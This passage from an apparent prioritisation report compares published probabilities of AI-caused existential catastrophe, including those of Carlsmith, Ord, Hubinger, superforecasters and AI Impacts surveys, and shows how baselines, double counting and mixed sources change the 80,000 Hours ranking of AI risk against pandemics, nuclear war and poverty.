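Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response. The superforecasters' written arguments had not moved him much, he was unsure how far to trust their record on long-range questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people rated the risk lower than he did. But he accepted that he should lower his estimate at least a little, because high numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in his view.

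### Whether long chains mislead

The most common objection to estimates like Carlsmith's is what the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* quotes his description, which is that someone who lists enough stages on the way to an outcome and multiplies their probabilities can get a small number for almost anything, including things that really happen.

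Multiplying the probabilities of several premises can give too low a total, partly because people are reluctant to give numbers close to 100%. If six premises should each get 95%, the total is 74%, but a cautious person who gives each one 80% gets 26%. A single chain of premises also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems and calls his total a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

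Shared assumptions can cause errors as large. Suppose people are equally likely to prove good or bad at managing AI, and three things could go wrong. Each has a 10% chance of going wrong if people are good at managing AI and a 90% chance if they are bad at it. Each therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three figures gives 12.5%. But if the first thing goes wrong, people are probably bad at managing AI, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If the second also goes wrong, the chance of the third rises to 89%. The correct chance of all three going wrong is 36.5%, nearly three times as high, which raises the score by 0.9.

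Carlsmith's method avoids this mistake if he estimates each premise's probability assuming that the earlier premises are true, but he concedes that people find it hard to fully imagine this. His reasoning relies on society's response in several places, so he may have counted some of the same optimism more than once.

Several participants could compare the product of their premise probabilities with a direct estimate, and in each case the product was lower. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall. Garfinkel's multiply to only 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have guessed closer to 2%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, compared with their direct answer of 1%, although multiplying medians from different people is unreliable. The largest of these gaps, a factor of five, changes the scale score by about 1.4 points.

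The comparisons don't show that the direct answers were better. A person who guesses the total may overlook how many things have to happen, and Carlsmith points out that a short argument can hide its steps. His own three-premise version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, gives 4.6%. As he says, its close agreement with his six-premise estimate is weak evidence, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

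Soares objects that Carlsmith divides catastrophe, rather than survival, into steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number much too low. He thinks survival requires many things to go right. If it required three, and a cautious person gave each an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of survival would be 51% and the risk 49%. Caution about assigning high probabilities to steps lowers Carlsmith's estimate of the risk but would raise this one. Anyone who multiplies steps this way should also estimate the overall risk directly and, if the two estimates differ widely, look for the premise responsible before choosing between them.

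### Public numbers without a model

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. This was his own view, not Anthropic's. He added that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and later said that the risk from current models was low. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% chance over the decade would grow to 54% by 2100.

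Hubinger's statement was clearer than most, but news reports still changed it. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the period as "this decade", which would end about six years before the period in his post. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's sentence as Financial Express quotes it. That condition would make the figure closer to a no-intervention baseline.

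Axios collected other publicly stated estimates at the time. It gave no time frame for any of them, and noted that people use p(doom) to mean the probability of extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

| Person | Stated probability | Event | Deadline | Uncapped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | p(doom), undefined | None given | 18.0 |
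| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None given | 16–16.8 |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | p(doom), undefined | None given | 16.6 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | p(doom), undefined | None given | 16–16.6 |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | Death of all humans | About 2036 | Above 16 |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom), undefined | None given | Unknown |

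Yampolskiy's near-certainty scores only 1.4 points more than Musk's 20%, because no probability can exceed 100%. LeCun's view sets no lower limit on the score. With a 1% chance of nuclear holocaust, the score would be 12 if an AI disaster were ten times less likely and 8 if it were a thousand times less likely. Anyone who uses LeCun's view has to choose both the chance of nuclear holocaust and how much less likely an AI disaster is, and the score will depend mostly on those choices.

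Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, similarly criticises Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, for giving a figure of 10%. Gold argues that people will take this for an expert estimate because of Hubinger's position, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

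Gold is right about the record, but the same objection applies to anyone who says the risk is close to zero. Carlsmith shares some of this discomfort and asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". He gives them anyway because readers would learn even less about what he believes from a phrase such as "significant risk", and would find it harder to disagree with him. Anyone ranking problems can't avoid judging the risk either, because leaving AI off the list treats its risk as negligible.

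### When to use one person's number

The first things to check in an estimate are the event and the deadline, because without them nobody can say what the probability measures. Hubinger specifies both. The figures from Hinton, Musk and Yampolskiy, at least as Axios reports them, lack one or both, so treating them as probabilities of extinction by 2100 would attribute to these people a claim they may not have made.

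When an estimate comes with its reasoning, readers can correct it. Someone who thinks Carlsmith is wrong about alignment, for example, can change that one premise in his report and keep the rest. Hubinger has explained some of his views elsewhere, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which describes several ways training could produce misaligned systems. He recalls having given a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from training on long tasks that reward acquiring resources and power, and he thinks misalignment from a model's initial training on text is increasingly unlikely. But a reader can't derive 10% within a decade from these judgements.

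Several people who give similar numbers may not have reached them independently. Carlsmith thanks Hubinger, Soares, Yudkowsky and Katja Grace, among others, for comments on earlier stages of his project. He also acknowledges that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily selected" for being concerned about it. Kokotajlo said his estimate partly reflected deference to people more pessimistic than himself. Counting each figure as separate evidence would give too much weight to what these people have learned from one another.

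No one has a track record of predicting extinctions, but Carlsmith's intermediate steps make it possible to learn something about the forecasts' accuracy before an existential catastrophe. If power-seeking AI did a trillion dollars of damage, his figures for the remaining premises would imply a 38% chance of existential catastrophe, and the superforecasters' figures would imply 2%. Both would have to raise their estimates, and what governments and companies did next would be evidence about who had judged the remaining risk better.

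Carlsmith's estimate is therefore the most useful of the individual numbers for a scale score, provided the reader checks each premise instead of adopting the total. His original figures give a score of 15.4, his revised total gives at least 16, and the superforecasters' direct estimate for the same argument gives 14.

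## Toby Ord's one in ten: counting or not counting the efforts people will make

Carlsmith's 5% allows for regulation and for people reacting to accidents, but many estimates don't make clear whether they do the same. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a one in ten chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He wrote that this figure already included the efforts he expected people to make, and that it would have been substantially higher without them. A one in ten chance scores 16. Whether to use that number or a higher one depends on how the person estimating scale also measures solvability and neglectedness.

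### What the one in ten includes

*Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) is an interview in which Ord splits his one in ten estimate into two parts. He saw about a 50% chance that somebody would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would lose control of its future if that happened. Multiplying the two gives 10%.

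Aird (2020), who compiled a database of published estimates, quotes more of Ord's reasoning. Ord based the 50% on his own knowledge of AI, and it agreed with surveys of experts and the public. For the 20%, he said that the people trying to align AI find it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. The 20% therefore relies on the views of AI safety researchers, which are the most likely to be skewed by who chooses to enter the field.

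Ord explains in the book that forecasters often assume "business as usual", meaning that concern about a risk and spending on it stay at today's level. He thought this would overstate the chance of a catastrophe, because people would probably respond as the dangers grew. His estimate for all existential risks together was one in six, the odds in Russian roulette, and he suggested that business as usual would mean playing with two bullets in the gun.

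Ord's two bullets for business as usual put the total risk at one in three, but we can't tell from that how much of the increase comes from AI. If the risk from AI doubled along with the total, it would be 20%, giving a score of 16.6. If the other risks stayed the same, the risk from AI would be about 28%, giving a score of 16.9. Business as usual therefore adds at most 0.9 of a point to Ord's score, unless some of the other risks would fall.

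That is less than the imprecision in the estimate itself. Ord says his numbers are meant to show the right order of magnitude and that he usually rounded them to the nearest factor of ten. On a logarithmic scale, everything from about 3% to 32% rounds to one in ten, a range that covers scores from 15 to 17.

Some readers thought even the order of magnitude was wrong. In a critical review of the book, James Fodor put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, which scores 11.4. Aird notes that the figure covers only one route to catastrophe, and that Fodor asked readers not to take it very seriously because he gave it mainly to show how much he disagreed with Ord.

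### How Ord's view has changed

Ord repeated the one in ten in February 2024, in a talk called *The Precipice Revisited*. He said that much had changed in AI since he wrote the book, but with "no clear direction for the overall risk". The leading systems were now language models, which are not inherently agents, so the scenario he had focused on in the book no longer applied directly. These models had also been trained on so much human writing that the challenge was now to make them care about ethics, rather than to give them enough information about it. But the race to build advanced AI had spread from a few labs to the largest companies in the world. Governments had started to take the danger seriously, which he counted as good news.

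In the same talk, Ord distinguished two reasons an estimate of a risk can change. People's efforts to limit climate change had lowered the risk by reducing carbon emissions. Scientists had also found that the climate was less likely to be extremely sensitive to carbon than they had feared, which showed that the risk had been lower all along.

Better regulation should lower an estimate that already counts future efforts only if the regulation goes beyond what the forecaster expected. Ord had assumed a serious response from the start, so the new interest from governments did not automatically reduce his 10%. Evidence that AI is easy to align would reduce both his 10% and the business-as-usual figure.

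By late 2025 one of the reassuring changes had partly reversed. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord says that reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for succeeding at tasks, has made language models more like agents again. He calls the case for existential risk from AI "certainly less speculative now", but adds that aligning these systems may still turn out not to be so hard.

His expectations about timing are relevant to the first half of his calculation. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) gives his median date for transformative AI as 2038. Ord means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to, and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. His 80% confidence interval runs from about three years to more than 100. If that interval leaves 10% on each side, he puts the chance of such AI within a century at just under 90%. Multiplying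 this by his 20% from 2020 gives almost 18%, for a score of 16.5. Ord may not accept that result, because transformative AI differs slightly from the event he gave a 50% chance in 2020, and he may have since revised the 20%.

In the same interview, Ord says that the effort to reduce the risk is "nowhere near commensurate" even with a 1% chance of extinction. If people are also doing less than he expected in 2020, his estimate should move towards the business-as-usual figure. But the effort could be far too small and still match what he expected.

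### The case for each baseline

An unconditional estimate, such as Ord's 10%, is the probability of catastrophe taking everything into account, including the efforts people will make to prevent it. The no-intervention baseline is the probability if nobody makes special efforts to prevent catastrophe. The business-as-usual probability lies between the two because it includes the efforts people already make but no additional ones.

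The main argument for the unconditional estimate is that it measures the risk left for an extra person to reduce. If other people will bring a 30% risk down to 10% anyway, a newcomer can prevent at most the remaining 10 percentage points. The unconditional estimate is also the only one of the three that describes what the forecaster expects to happen.

Ord's 10% already counts the efforts he expects people to make, which can make successful work look pointless. A city with a good fire brigade rarely burns down, so a council that valued the brigade by the remaining risk of a great fire might close it. If enough people read 10% as a reason to work on something else, some of the expected work won't be done and the risk will be higher.

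The no-intervention baseline avoids this because it describes the whole problem, however much work others are likely to do on it. It suits a decision about a whole field, such as whether a government should fund any AI safety research at all. In the example above, the field removes 20 percentage points of risk, which a funder who looked only at the remaining 10% could not see.

But it's hard to say what a world without special efforts would look like. Training a model to follow instructions is a kind of alignment work, and companies would do some of it just to have a product people will buy. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that a superintelligence built with no alignment work at all might have a 90% chance or more of causing an existential catastrophe. For one built in 2022, after a limited amount of work, he guesses 50%. The 90% is for a world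 where companies skip even the alignment work that would be profitable, so it is probably too high for a world that lacks only special efforts.

### Why the choice can cancel out

Either baseline gives the same answer about where an extra person should work, provided the solvability score uses the same baseline. Suppose the risk is 30% without special efforts and 10% with the efforts people will probably make, and that doubling those efforts would lower it to 9%. The doubling removes one percentage point either way, which is a tenth of a 10% risk or a thirtieth of a 30% risk.

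| Baselines | Scale score | Share solved by doubling | Solvability score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for both | 16 | 10% | 6 | 22 |
| 30% for both | 16.95 | 3.3% | 5.05 | 22 |
| 30% for scale, 10% for solvability | 16.95 | 10% | 6 | 22.95 |

If p is the baseline probability of catastrophe and doubling the effort reduces it by d, then scale is p and solvability is d/p. Their product is p × (d/p) = d, so the baseline cancels out.

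The last row is wrong. Doubling the effort would remove only one percentage point, but the row gives three (a tenth of 30%), which overstates the value of the work by a factor of three.

This is easy to do by accident when the two scores come from different sources. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems*, which introduced the numerical definition of solvability, describes extra resources as reducing the damage a problem does, which most naturally means the damage that remains despite current efforts. Someone who pairs that kind of solvability score with a high no-intervention probability will get too high a total.

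The further apart the baselines are, the larger the error. McAleese's 90% and Ord's 20% are both conditional on AI more intelligent than humanity arriving, but McAleese assumes no alignment work, while Ord assumes a serious response. Combining the 90% with a solvability score based on the 20% would overstate the value of the work by a factor of 4.5, or 1.3 points.

The published scale's ceiling causes a separate problem. If 80,000 Hours' rubric caps the score for 30% at 16, the second row adds up to 21.05 instead of 22, and the work looks only a third as valuable as it is. The 10% baseline is therefore the better choice on the capped scale, since it stays within the limit.

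### Counting the same efforts twice

Expected efforts can also lower the neglectedness score, since a newcomer adds a smaller percentage to a larger field. Someone who lowers both the scale score and the neglectedness score because many people will work on AI safety may be counting those people's efforts twice.

Suppose the risk is 30% with today's 1,000 workers, and each doubling of the workforce removes five percentage points. If the field grows to 16,000 people, which takes four doublings, the risk falls to 10%. One more doubling would halve the remaining risk to 5%.

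| Calculation | Scale | Solvability | Neglectedness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field stays at 1,000 | 17.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 29.4 |
| Field grows to 16,000 | 16.0 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 27.0 |
| Field grows, but solvability stays the same | 16.0 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 26.0 |

The growth of the field makes an extra worker 16 times less valuable, because doubling the field still removes five percentage points of risk but now takes 16 times as many people. This accounts for the 2.4-point fall from the first row to the second. In the third row, the user lowers scale and neglectedness but forgets that five percentage points are now a larger share of the remaining problem. The extra worker then looks 48 times less valuable, which is too pessimistic by a factor of three.

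Lowering both scores is not always a mistake, however. Suppose each doubling of the field removes the same share of the remaining risk. If four doublings take the risk from 30% to 10%, each removes about 24% of the risk left at that point. Solvability then stays the same as the field grows, and an extra worker really is 48 times less valuable. Lowering both scores is therefore double counting only if the benefit of a doubling shrinks more slowly than the risk. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth for AI, so it is safer to estimate directly how many percentage points of risk a doubling would remove at the size the field will probably reach.

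The opposite error may be more common. Ord's 10% assumes that people will make much greater efforts in future, while 80,000 Hours' figure of around 1,000 workers describes the field at one time. Someone who puts both into the framework counts the future efforts when estimating scale, which lowers it, but not when estimating neglectedness. In the example, that gives 16.0 + 7.4 + 6.0 = 29.4, which is 16 times too high if early and late work are equally useful. The error is smaller if later researchers build on earlier discoveries, because early work is then worth more.

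Problems of this kind are a known weakness of the framework. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* reports Robert Wiblin's argument that the boundaries between the three questions are vague and lead to double counting. 80,000 Hours makes the same criticism of the informal version and offers its quantitative version as more precise. The formulas prevent double counting only if the user measures all three factors from the same starting point.

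Another way to avoid counting existing work twice is to ask how important a problem would be if nobody were working on it, and how much progress a given effort would then make. This way, existing work counts only towards neglectedness. The user has to treat every problem in the comparison the same way, because otherwise a problem that many people already work on will look too small next to AI.

### When the question doesn't say

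Most questions about AI catastrophe don't mention future efforts to prevent one. Taken literally, AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment asks for an unconditional estimate, which takes those efforts into account because they will affect whether a catastrophe happens. Several teams in the 2022 tournament evidently read their question that way.

Survey respondents who answer in a few seconds may not think carefully about whether to count the efforts people will make. Someone who pictures today's systems becoming more powerful while everything else stays the same is in effect assuming business as usual. Aird, who had to interpret many estimates when compiling a database of them, warns that it is often hard to tell which conditions an estimate assumes. The survey at Harvard was unusual in stating that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, but it did not ask for a second probability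 without that assumption.

This could noticeably change a survey's average. In 2024 the mean answer to AI Impacts' three extinction questions was 18.2%. Suppose half of the respondents assumed business as usual and therefore gave numbers twice as high as their unconditional estimates. The mean unconditional estimate would then have been about 12%, and the score would fall from 16.5 to 16.2.

None of the surveys discussed so far asked the same people for both probabilities, but the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has given a pair of estimates. As Aird interprets his comments, Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI working against humans at about 5%, or about 10% without additional work by longtermists. He appears to have raised these figures in 2020 to about 9% and 15%. Aird cautions that Shah may not have meant the comments very literally, and it is unclear whether the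 higher figures assume that longtermists stop working on the problem or just do no more than they already do. In either case, other people would still be trying to prevent a catastrophe, so even the higher figures don't estimate the risk without any intervention.

Shah's two numbers differed by a factor of 2 at first and 1.7 later, close to the factor of 2 that Ord suggested for all risks together. Two people are a very small sample, and Shah and Ord left out different efforts. But if a factor of two is typical, not knowing which baseline a respondent used makes the score uncertain by about 0.6 of a point.

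AI Impacts could measure this by adding a sentence about future efforts to the question for a random half of respondents. In 2023, about 650 people answered each of the two less common versions of its extinction question. Groups of that size could show a difference of four percentage points if answers varied as much as they have in the past. A better survey would ask each person for three probabilities: with no special efforts, with today's efforts, and with the efforts they expect. The differences would show how much each person thinks the work achieves, which is most of the information needed for a solvability score.

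### The scores

| Estimate | Probability | Uncapped score |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, counting expected efforts | 10% | 16 |
| Ord, business as usual, if AI risk doubles with the total | 20% | 16.6 |
| Ord, business as usual, if the whole increase comes from AI | 28% | 16.9 |
| Shah, counting expected efforts | 5%, later 9% | 15.4, later 15.9 |
| Shah, without additional longtermist work | 10%, later 15% | 16, later 16.4 |

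Ord's one in ten is the right figure to use with a solvability score that covers only work beyond what people will do anyway. The higher figures, 20% and 28%, should be paired with a lower solvability score. They also depend on an assumption about how his total divides between AI and other risks, because Ord gave no business-as-usual probability for AI alone.

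## How the choice changes the ranking of AI against other problems

Ord's estimate of one in ten matches the figure 80,000 Hours gave in its AI problem profile in 2022. The organisation also ranks problems and explains the assumptions behind its ranking, so its work is useful for testing where a different probability would matter.

### The probabilities and rankings of 80,000 Hours

In 2017, 80,000 Hours put the chance of a "severe, even existential catastrophe" from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%, which corresponds to a scale score of 14 to 16. Another version of the early profile gave a single figure of about 10%. Both versions included disasters that were severe but not existential.

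Hilton (2022), in the 80,000 Hours profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at around 10%. He based this on other people's estimates, and two colleagues who edited and reviewed the profile broadly agreed with its conclusions. He noted that some experts thought the risk was as low as 0.5% or much higher than 50%, and that 80,000 Hours was open to either being right. A risk of 0.5% scores 13.4 for scale, and a risk of 50% scores 17.4. The difference is four points, and 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is more pressing than another when it leads by that much.

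*New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (Qureshi, 2025) announced a replacement for the 2022 profile. The summary of the new profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, gives no overall probability, though it still ranks the problem among the most pressing. The new profile is also narrower than the 2022 one, covering only AI systems that seek power. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gives the latest account of the ranking in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. He cites AI researchers' median of "over 5%" for an extremely bad outcome (AI Impacts reported exactly 5% in 2023) and says that 5% is too low. His own score is therefore above 15.4, but he gives no figure.

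80,000 Hours has stopped publishing numerical scores for problems. Arden Koehler, then its website director, explained in a forum reply that the rough calculations had not been driving the organisation's views and that the numbers suggested "a misleading sense of precision". Koehler instead started from the previous list, collected the opinions of staff and outside advisers, and made the final decision. A commenter suggested a new scoring model built on the factors that did drive those views, but Koehler guessed that its results would still look more precise than they were.

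A member of 80,000 Hours once put the scale of AI at 100 to 1,000 times that of factory farming, a gap of four to six points. If AI scored 16, factory farming scored roughly 10 to 12.

In 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts loss of control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics at the top of its list, and Todd calls the three "nearly tied". Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change come after them. Since April 2025, 80,000 Hours has concentrated on AI and no longer actively investigates unrelated problems, so its views on those come mainly from past research. It is "pretty sure" that its exact order is wrong in at least some ways.

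Judgement now determines the order of the official list, so lowering one input doesn't automatically move AI down it. The old rubric can still show how sensitive such a ranking is to the probability of AI catastrophe.

### AI's score under each source

The forecasts by groups in this table are medians unless marked otherwise.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Probability | Uncapped score | Extinction probability? |
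|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% | 16.8 | No |
| AI Impacts, 2024, mean | Extinction or disempowerment | None | 18.3% | 16.5 | No |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Death of all humans | About 2036 | Above 10% | Above 16 | Yes |
| Carlsmith, 2022 revision | Existential catastrophe through disempowerment | 2070 | Above 10% | Above 16 | No |
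| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment | None | 10% | 16 | No |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | About 2120 | 10% | 16 | No |
| Hilton, 2022 | Existential catastrophe | About 2122 | Around 10% | 16 | No |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | None | 5% | 15.4 | No |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe through disempowerment | 2070 | 5% | 15.4 | No |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Global catastrophe | 2100 | 5% | 15.4 | No |
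| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 15.0 | Yes |
| Panel superforecasters, 2026 | Global catastrophe | 2100 | 2.4% | 14.8 | No |
| Superforecasters on Carlsmith's argument, 2023 | Existential catastrophe through disempowerment | 2070 | 1% | 14 | No |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 13.2 | Yes |
| David Thorstad | Existential catastrophe through disempowerment | 2070 | 0.00002% | 4.6 | No |

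Only three of the 15 rows are probabilities of extinction. The three figures of 5% are for three different events.

Excluding Thorstad's, the scores range from 13.2 to 16.8. A four-point lead for AI calculated with the summit's 25% would shrink to 0.4 points with the superforecasters' 0.38%. Replacing the highest of these estimates with the lowest can therefore reduce a confident ranking to a near tie, but can't reverse it.

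### Engineered pandemics and nuclear war

Both problems can also end in extinction, so their scores come from the same column of the rubric as AI's. For all three problems, Ord estimated the probability of existential catastrophe within 100 years, and the 2022 tournament produced median probabilities of extinction by 2100.

| Source | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% (16) | 3.3% (15.0) | 0.1% (12) |
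| Tournament experts | 3% (15.0) | 1% (14) | 0.55% (13.5) |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% (13.2) | 0.01% (10) | 0.074% (11.7) |

AI ranks first in every row, even though the superforecasters' probability for it is 26 times lower than Ord's. Its lead over second place is largest in the superforecasters' row, where AI is about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Ord and the experts both put the risk from AI at three times the risk from engineered pandemics.

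Being equally sceptical of every estimate does not change this order. Dividing every probability in the table by ten takes two points off every score, so the gaps stay the same. To move AI out of first place, a reader needs a reason to distrust the AI estimates more than the others. One such reason is that the AI estimate relies more on theory than the nuclear one, because nuclear weapons have killed people and no AI takeover has happened. Selection may also have inflated the AI estimate more, since people who already worry about a risk are more likely to study it.

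The experts' row combines figures from different groups, because specialists in each subject supplied the figure for that subject. If AI specialists overestimate their risk by a factor more than three times as large as biologists do theirs, the true order of those two risks is reversed. The superforecasters' row avoids this problem, because the same group judged all three risks.

The ranking can also depend on which event is being forecast. For a global catastrophe by 2100, the superforecasters put nuclear war first, at 4%, and AI second, at 2.13%. The experts still put AI first, at 12%, ahead of nuclear war at 8%. A nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity without coming close to killing everyone. 80,000 Hours explains that more than half the population would probably survive even an all-out war followed by a nuclear winter, though billions might starve. A reader who trusts the superforecasters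 and cares mainly about people alive today could therefore reasonably rank nuclear war above AI.

A commenter under Arden Koehler's reply proposed replacing the single list with several, each for a different goal. He expected pandemic work to rank first for reducing global catastrophes and AI work for reducing extinction. Based on the tournament's figures, nuclear war is a stronger candidate than pandemics for the top of the catastrophe list, but separate lists would at least distinguish global catastrophes from extinction.

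### How mixing sources creates a false ranking

Ord and the superforecasters both put AI first. But suppose someone takes the probability for AI from the superforecasters, because they have the best forecasting record, and the probability for pandemics from Ord, because his book is well known. AI then scores 13.2 and pandemics 15.0, so pandemics look almost nine times as important. The order changes only because Ord gives higher probabilities than the superforecasters do.

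Comparing Ord's estimate for AI with the superforecasters' estimate for pandemics exaggerates AI's lead. Ord's 10% is 1,000 times the superforecasters' 0.01%, a gap of six points. Ord's own estimates for the two risks differ by a factor of three, and the superforecasters' differ by a factor of 38.

The ranking can also be wrong when the probabilities are for different events, even if each comes from a credible source. 80,000 Hours cites Metaculus forecasts for events that reduce the population by at least 10% before 2100: 13.68% for a pandemic or biological weapon, 10.8% for nuclear war and 2.16% for climate change. These three are comparable because they use the same threshold, but AI researchers' 5% is for extinction or disempowerment. Using the 13.68% and the 5% gives scale scores of 16.3 for pandemics and 15.4 for AI. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a biological catastrophe only an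 8% chance of killing at least 95% of people. Multiplying 13.68% by 8% gives about a 1.1% chance of a biological catastrophe that severe, which lowers the pandemic score to 14.1, below AI's.

Even the corrected comparison takes its probabilities from two groups of people. The safest rule is to take all the probabilities in a ranking from the same people, for the same event and deadline, and then repeat the ranking with another source. If AI stays first each time, the choice of source doesn't affect whether AI ranks first.

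### AI's share of the total risk

For each member of the 2026 expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 as a share of the probability of one from any cause. The median share was 67% assuming rapid AI progress and roughly 30% assuming slow progress. Calculating the share for each expert separately avoids the errors that come from dividing one group median by another.

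If AI accounts for 67% of the risk of catastrophe, it is about twice as likely to cause one as everything else combined, so no other single problem can rank above it. At 30%, AI's rank depends on how the remaining risk is divided. AI would still come first if nuclear war, pandemics and other causes each accounted for less than 30%, but not if one of them accounted for 40%. The pace of AI progress can therefore determine whether AI is clearly the largest risk or only one of several large ones.

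These shares are for events that kill a tenth of humanity. AI's share of extinction risk could be higher, since nuclear wars and pandemics usually leave survivors.

The panel also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI routes as substantial risks in their own right. This disagreement makes ranking difficult because a pandemic that terrorists design with AI counts as both an AI problem and a pandemic problem.

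In an invented example, the probability is 2% for an AI takeover, 1% for a pandemic designed with AI and 0.5% for any other engineered pandemic. If the pandemic designed with AI counts towards AI, the risk from AI is six times the risk from pandemics. If it counts towards pandemics, the risk from AI is only a third larger. Counting it under both gives a total of 4.5%, when the true total is 3.5%. 80,000 Hours lists the use of AI to create catastrophic weapons as a separate problem, which prevents double counting as long as the estimates for AI takeover and pandemics leave it out.

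### Ending extreme poverty

Comparing AI with poverty or disease requires a second column of the 80,000 Hours rubric. There, 80,000 Hours gives a score of 14 both to ending extreme poverty and to cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On scale alone, AI therefore outranks extreme poverty only if the chosen probability of AI catastrophe, p, is above 1%.

AI scores 15.0 and ranks first using the 3% estimate from the tournament's AI experts, but it scores 13.2 and poverty ranks first using the superforecasters' 0.38%. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave exactly 1%, which puts AI and poverty in a tie.

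Someone deciding where to work also needs to consider neglectedness and solvability. AI scores much higher on neglectedness. Governments spend well over $100 billion a year on overseas aid, so poverty scores 0, the lowest score on the rubric. 80,000 Hours puts grants and government funding for AI alignment and control at about $1 billion, a deliberately high estimate, which scores 4. Its figure of around 1,000 workers would score 6, but under the rubric the lower score applies when the funding and staffing scores differ. Solvability is the hardest factor to judge. A starting assumption is that doubling the effort would solve 1% of either problem, which scores 4.

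| | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, p = 10% | 16 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| AI, p = 3% | 15.0 | 4 | 4 | 23.0 |
| AI, p = 0.38% | 13.2 | 4 | 4 | 21.2 |
| AI, p = 0.01% | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Extreme poverty | 14 | 0 | 4 | 18 |

AI leads by six points when p is 10%. Each tenfold cut in p reduces that lead by two points, so the two problems tie when p is 0.01%. The superforecasters' estimate no longer reverses the order, but it does reduce AI's lead to 3.2 points, below 80,000 Hours' four-point threshold.

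Assuming that the problems are equally solvable favors AI. Health workers know how to prevent malaria, and trials have measured how well the methods work, whereas researchers still disagree about what would make advanced AI safe. Hilton called AI risk "moderately tractable" but said that assessments vary enormously. If doubling aid would solve ten times as large a share of its problem as doubling AI safety work would, AI's lead shrinks from six points to four, and the two problems tie at a 0.1% probability of catastrophe. If the share is 100 times as large, the lead is two points and they tie at 1% again, so the choice between 3% and 0.38% again determines which problem ranks higher.

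A six-point difference also represents a factor of 1,000, and 80,000 Hours doesn't believe that problems differ as much as its scores can suggest. A very high score may contain a mistake, and work on a problem that seems less pressing may help in unexpected ways. If such benefits added two points to the score for work on poverty, the probability of catastrophe at which AI and poverty tie would rise from 0.01% to 0.1%.

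### When neglectedness matters more than the probability

Estimates of how many people work on AI safety have been almost as uncertain as p. In 2022 Hilton estimated that about 300 people worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. The ends of that interval give scores of 8 and 5.6, a larger difference than changing p from 1% to 10% makes. A 2025 analysis cited by 80,000 Hours found about 1,100 people. If the two counts are comparable, the field's growth has lowered AI's score by 1.1 points since 2022, as much as lowering p from 10% to 2.7% would.

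The choice of probabilities also affects how AI ranks against pandemics. With Ord's probabilities, the risk from AI is three times as large as the risk from pandemics. 80,000 Hours puts spending on preventing the worst pandemics at up to $10 billion, ten times its figure for AI. For the two problems to rank equally, doubling the work on pandemics would have to remove a share of pandemic risk about 30 times as large as the share of AI risk that doubling the work on AI would remove. That may be believable, since 80,000 Hours calls pandemics an unusually solvable problem and lists proven types of measures, such as stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring waste water. With the superforecasters' probabilities, however, the share would have to be about 380 times as large.

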